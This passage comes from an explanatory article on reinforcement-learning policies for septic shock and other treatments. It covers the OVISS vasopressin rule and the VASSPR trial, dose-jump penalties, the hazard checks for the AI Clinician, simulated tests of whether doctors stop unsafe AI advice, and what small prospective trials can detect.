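| Median dose of other vasopressors at the start | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
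| 28-day mortality | 31.8% | 33.0% | – | – |

(The VASSPR percentages for vasopressin cover the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ between the strategies. OVISS doses are for norepinephrine alone.)

The difference in dose between the trial's two groups was about as large as the one between the OVISS rule and clinicians, but mortality differed by only 1.2 percentage points. Both groups had a median of 29 days free of kidney replacement therapy, so the trial did not show that benefit either. If patients are analysed as individually randomised, a rough interval for the mortality difference runs from 4 points lower to 2 points higher, but it could be wider because the trial randomised hospitals. A small benefit is still possible. The OVISS rule would also treat more additional patients than the trial's lower threshold did.

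The rule gives vasopressin to nearly nine patients in ten, so it can gain little over a fixed threshold by choosing which patients to treat. Most of its advantage would have to come from starting earlier and treating more people, and VASSPR found little or no gain from doing that.

### From the records to a trial of the rule

Before VASSPR was published, clinicians drew different conclusions from OVISS. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, who took OVISS as support for starting vasopressin earlier but did not think it showed that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Lesnick found the study interesting but not a reason to change practice. The Bottom Line favoured a clinical evaluation in which a doctor checks every recommendation, preferably after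 the developers had updated the algorithm.

HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports a plan to bring the model into clinical use, but no trial of the rule seems to have been registered. Two other trials concern when to start vasopressin. FindATrial's *Comparing early vasopressin to norepinephrine for treating septic shock* describes one in Brazil that is meant to compare early vasopressin with vasopressin as a rescue treatment in 2,800 patients. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes the other, at the Cleveland Clinic, which uses prompts in the electronic record to compare early and standard timing.

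A trial that compared the OVISS rule only with usual care would be a poor test, because the rule could differ from usual care simply by using more vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the rule with simple alternatives, such as waiting for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 or a lactate above 4. Murray and colleagues consider these thresholds too late to be clinically relevant and suggest a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, a lactate above 2, or six hours from the onset of shock. A trial comparing the rule with one of their suggested thresholds could show whether the other measurements in the rule help patients.

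## Dose limits, clinician review and trials on patients

A hospital running a trial of the OVISS rule would want protection against dangerous recommendations. Software can block doses that doctors know to be harmful, and a doctor can check the rest. These safeguards don't correct the Q-values. They can stop a bad recommendation caused by confounding or extrapolation error, but only if somebody can recognise it as bad.

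### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so patients react quickly to a new dose. A sudden cut can make their blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can raise it too far or make the heartbeat irregular. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually. A policy that picks each dose from the patient's current state alone has no limit on how much the dose can change from one decision to the next.

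Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, counted how often a learned policy made such jumps. They trained a deep Q-network on MIMIC-III with the usual five levels of each drug. The median doses of the vasopressor levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min, so the largest possible jump was between 0 and 0.786. They then redesigned the policy to avoid that jump:

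| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Redesigned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest jump at least once (of 2,160) | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |

The learned policy gave vasopressors more often, so it had more chances to make a jump in dose, but this can hardly explain a rate 13 times the clinicians'. Even the clinicians' 2.6% may overstate how often they made such jumps. If the intervals were four hours long, as in the AI Clinician, a dose that a nurse raised in small steps could look like one jump.

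The policy's figures come from hospital stays in which clinicians set the doses. When the policy recommended the top dose level, the patient often received a different dose, and the policy's next recommendation was based on the patient's condition after that dose. The number of jumps in the recommended dose could be higher or lower if patients received the doses the policy recommended.

The redesign had two parts. Jia and colleagues added the latest change in dose to the patient's state, and they added a penalty to the training loss:

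penalty = λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

Only the jump between 0 and 0.786 exceeds 0.75. A rise from 0.04 to 0.786 is nearly twentyfold, but it is a change of 0.746 and so is not penalized. Jia and colleagues report that the jumps generally became smaller, but the penalty as printed may have contributed little to this. A small adjustment to the network usually leaves the recommended dose unchanged, so the penalty gives training almost no signal about which way to adjust. The extra information in the state may have helped more. The researchers made both changes together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

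The usual evaluations did not detect the jumps. Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a higher value than the redesigned one. In the concordance plots for both policies, mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses matched the recommended ones. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign that each policy was valid, although one of them would have made the most extreme change possible in a third of patients.

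### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Two years later, some of the same researchers joined members of the AI Clinician team to check that system for known dangers. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) borrowed a procedure from safety engineering, in which developers first name the hazards and then turn each into a limit that a computer can check. They chose four hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

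| Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 cases |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Arterial pressure 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Arterial pressure 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

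Among 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, or 6.6% fewer. The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, so either some decisions met two definitions or the published total is off by exactly 1,000. The AI Clinician did better on three of the hazards, but the difference was not significant for the fourth, withholding fluid from patients with low pressure in both arteries and veins.

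Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every unsafe decision in the records, an amount they chose by trial and error. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% below the clinicians' total but only 6% below the original system's.

The fall was probably small for several reasons. A high enough estimate of survival can outweigh the penalty. The penalty also applied only to unsafe decisions that clinicians had made, so it could not lower the value of an unsafe treatment that nobody had tried in a given state. If the retrained version still gives the same advice to everyone in a state, a patient with a pressure of 54 can also get the same recommendation as one at 58.

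A hard limit would reduce the count to zero, because software could check the four definitions before displaying any advice. But the limits are difficult to set. Festor and colleagues note that doctors have not agreed on thresholds for low or high blood pressure in these patients, and that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need a high pressure. For borderline cases, a warning that the doctor can override seems better than a block.

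The comparison with clinicians is hard to interpret. When arterial pressure was below 55, clinicians' decisions met the definition of unsafe more than half the time, and it would be surprising if they were wrong that often. These patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Others may have been receiving comfort care. The researchers selected the data to limit the influence of such reasons, but selection cannot remove reasons that nobody recorded. The AI Clinician's lower count could mean that it is safer, or that it recommends treating low pressure that doctors had good reason to leave untreated.

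Festor and colleagues also tested the retrained system on its training data, using the same four definitions that shaped its reward. The result is good evidence that the penalty changed the recommendations in the intended direction, but the test did not cover dangers outside those definitions. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. If survival still scored 100 and death −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, so these estimates probably have the same weakness as those in the original article.

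Written limits have an advantage over methods that learn from outcomes because they don't need outcome data. Software can block a jump from 0 to 0.786 even if no patient in the records had one, and even if confounding made it look beneficial. But experts have to anticipate the danger and define it using recorded measurements. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with an unrecorded sign of severe illness, the harmful policy withheld a drug that half of similar patients also went without, so experts writing limits would not have seen this as a hazard.

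### Doctors faced with unsafe advice

If a bad recommendation falls within the written limits, the doctor at the bedside has to catch it. Researchers tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six invented patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluids and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation, and could then change the prescription. The doctor also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

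The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made 76 of the 228 unsafe, with doses far too high or far too low. They told the doctors that the system had done well on old records but had never been tested on current patients. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked a senior colleague's opinion. About six would have gone ahead unchecked. Each doctor also had one unsafe case in which the nurse argued for the opposite decision. Thirty-six of the 38 kept to their decisions, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation changed their minds and accepted it.

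They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe. At these rates, doctors would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones, letting eight or nine through, and would also stop about 276 of the safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor's own choice is as good, but it removes any benefit the policy might have had for that patient.

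Advice can also influence a doctor without being accepted outright. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so prescriptions could shift further, and the shift seemed to come mainly from doctors who also asked for senior help.

The screen offered four kinds of explanation for each recommendation. Eye-tracking data, usable for 19 of the doctors, showed that these doctors looked at the system's screen more when the advice was unsafe. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. The doctors therefore do not seem to have used the explanations to recognise unsafe advice, although eye movements cannot show how much a glance at an explanation affected the decision.

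These rejection rates apply to gross errors. The researchers designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate, and an independent panel agreed. In one case, the system recommended stopping norepinephrine for a man in severe shock after bowel surgery. Doctors would probably reject moderately wrong recommendations less often.

### Useful novelty or an artefact?

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making decisions about real patients from hospital records, with the AI Clinician's recommendations on a screen. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the system and in their own decisions, but did not seem to make them follow the advice more often. This is a little worrying, because confidence helps only if the decision is right, and nobody knew the right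 decision for these patients.

Sivaraman and colleagues describe four ways clinicians responded to the system's recommendations. Some ignored the system throughout. A second group relied on at least part of its advice in every decision. A third considered each recommendation and then accepted or rejected it as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and rejecting, changing or delaying another.

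When a doctor accepts only part of a policy's recommendation, the result is a treatment that nobody has evaluated. Suppose the policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor, and the doctor cuts the fluid but leaves the vasopressor unchanged. The patient then gets less fluid without the extra vasopressor that was supposed to make up for it, and the policy's estimated value does not apply to this combination. The doctor may still be right, since the estimate may have been wrong.

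The harder problem is that a real improvement and an artefact can look the same. Both are recommendations that doctors would not have made. If the cause is confounding, the doctor may have an advantage, because the missing information may be visible at the bedside. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose that doctors see the policy's advice to withhold the drug but still give it to 90% of the severely ill, as they did before, and follow the advice for everyone else. The number of deaths would be

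450 × 50% + 50 × 60% + 500 × 20% = 355

The figure would be 400 if doctors always followed the policy and 350 if they never used it. Review prevents most of the harm, but the patients gain nothing from the system.

Doctors have less to go on when the error comes from extrapolation. If five earlier patients received an unusual dose and all survived, the policy may recommend that dose, and a doctor who has never used it has no experience to compare with the estimate. Developers could show how many similar patients received the dose next to each recommendation. A doctor who sees that only five did can treat the advice as a guess, but still won't know whether the dose works. A list of the most influential measurements would not help, because it describes the same fitted model.

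Sivaraman and colleagues cite experiments with other medical advice systems in which experienced clinicians often dismissed advice regardless of its quality, while novices relied too much on wrong advice. If doctors reject all unusual advice, they avoid the policy's unusual mistakes, but their hospital has little reason to install the policy.

### Three trials on patients

Very few developers have tested their policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 used only existing records, two used simulated patients, and three included a prospective trial on people.

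Two of the three trials tested daily treatment plans. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that adjusted insulin injections for hospital patients. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an app that plans exercises, drinking and toilet visits for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The third trial, reported in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023), involved an implanted device that sends electrical pulses into the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

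| | Insulin | Incontinence app | Brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Length | Up to 5 days | 3 months | Monthly clinic visits |
| Comparison | Same patients at the start | Same patients at the start | Continuous stimulation at a fixed strength |
| Oversight | Physician confirmed or rejected doses twice a day | Preset safety ranges, clinician review of uncertain advice | Performance estimated before each test, tests during clinic visits |
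| Main result | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day | Similar control of symptoms with less energy |

Wang and colleagues developed the insulin policy from the records of 12,981 patients. They first trained a model to predict each patient's glucose, then trained the policy on the model's predictions. They also rewarded the policy for agreeing with the clinicians' doses, to keep it within a reasonable range. Before the trial, they compared the policy's doses for 40 patients with those of an expert panel. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, junior doctors' by 1.46 and senior doctors' by 0.95.

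During the trial, the share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% on the first day to 86% on the last. Time below the range stayed close to 1%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, the most dangerous result of too much insulin. These figures are encouraging, but the trial had no control group, and patients are admitted for this treatment because their glucose is high. To calculate how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues assumed from earlier research and their own hospital's data that clinicians would lower a mean glucose of about 11 mmol/L by 2.5 mmol/L, and the policy lowered it by the same amount. The results are therefore consistent with the policy doing as well as ordinary care, but they are not evidence that it does better.

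Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, so the trial tested the policy under physician supervision. The 9.8% they did not adopt were presumably those that looked most unusual or risky, and the trial cannot show how following them would have affected patients.

The incontinence trial also had no control group, and its patients had more time to improve regardless of the app. Eleven of the 16 men had had surgery one to three months earlier, and Fan and colleagues note that leakage typically lasts three to 12 months. They call their findings exploratory and draw no conclusion about whether the app works. The algorithm's reward depended on whether patients kept to their training and avoided abrupt changes, not directly on whether leakage decreased. The worst likely mistake, such as 15 extra minutes of exercises, is mild compared with a wrong dose of insulin.

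The brain-stimulation trial was the smallest but had the best data for learning, because some of its records came from a controller that set pulse strength at random within a permitted range. Random settings avoid confounding and provide data across the whole range. Hospital records rarely contain randomized doses.

Gao and colleagues also worked in cycles. They collected data at a visit, retrained the policies offline, estimated which would do best, and tested those at the next visit. If a setting's benefit had been overestimated, the next visit could reveal the mistake, a correction that purely offline learning lacks. They also compared their off-policy estimates with the actual results and report that the estimates were accurate. This approach suits a treatment whose effects appear quickly and whose settings a clinician can change back, but it would be much harder to justify for vasopressors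 in septic shock.

None of the three trials took place in intensive care, and together they included 36 people.

### What a trial can detect

A trial without a control group can find obvious failures, such as a faulty data feed or doses that cause immediate harm. But if confounding made a policy somewhat worse than ordinary care, the trial would easily miss it, because many patients improve under either.

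A large randomised comparison with ordinary care can reveal such harm. In the invented example, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% mortality under the policy and 35% under the clinicians. If doctors could override the policy as described above, the comparison would be between 35.5% and 35%, and no realistic trial would find a difference. That result would be fair for the policy under close supervision, but it would be weak evidence about what happens if doctors later get used to the system and stop checking.

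Rare recommendations are harder to test, even in a randomised trial. Suppose a policy gives 1% of patients an unusual treatment that lowers their survival from 80% to 50%, and makes the same choices as doctors for everyone else. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, ten in the policy group receive the unusual treatment and about three of them die because of it. This raises the group's mortality by 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 1.8 points. The policy would probably appear as safe as ordinary care.

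A small trial may be too short for a policy's dangerous recommendation to occur. The insulin trial covered at most 80 patient-days. If the policy recommended a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 patient-days, the chance of seeing one during the trial would be at most 8%. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia is also weak evidence of safety by itself. If the true risk were 17% per patient, a group of 16 would have no cases one time in 20.

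Larger trials help, but researchers could also use patients more efficiently by randomising only the decisions on which the policy and the doctor disagree. When they agree, the patient receives the same treatment in either group and adds only noise to the comparison. When they disagree and the doctor considers both options acceptable, the treatment could be chosen at random, and every randomised decision would then provide information about a departure from practice. The doctor would still have to reject any recommendation that seemed dangerous, so the trial would provide no evidence on those recommendations, which may include most of the ones for treatments with almost no precedent.
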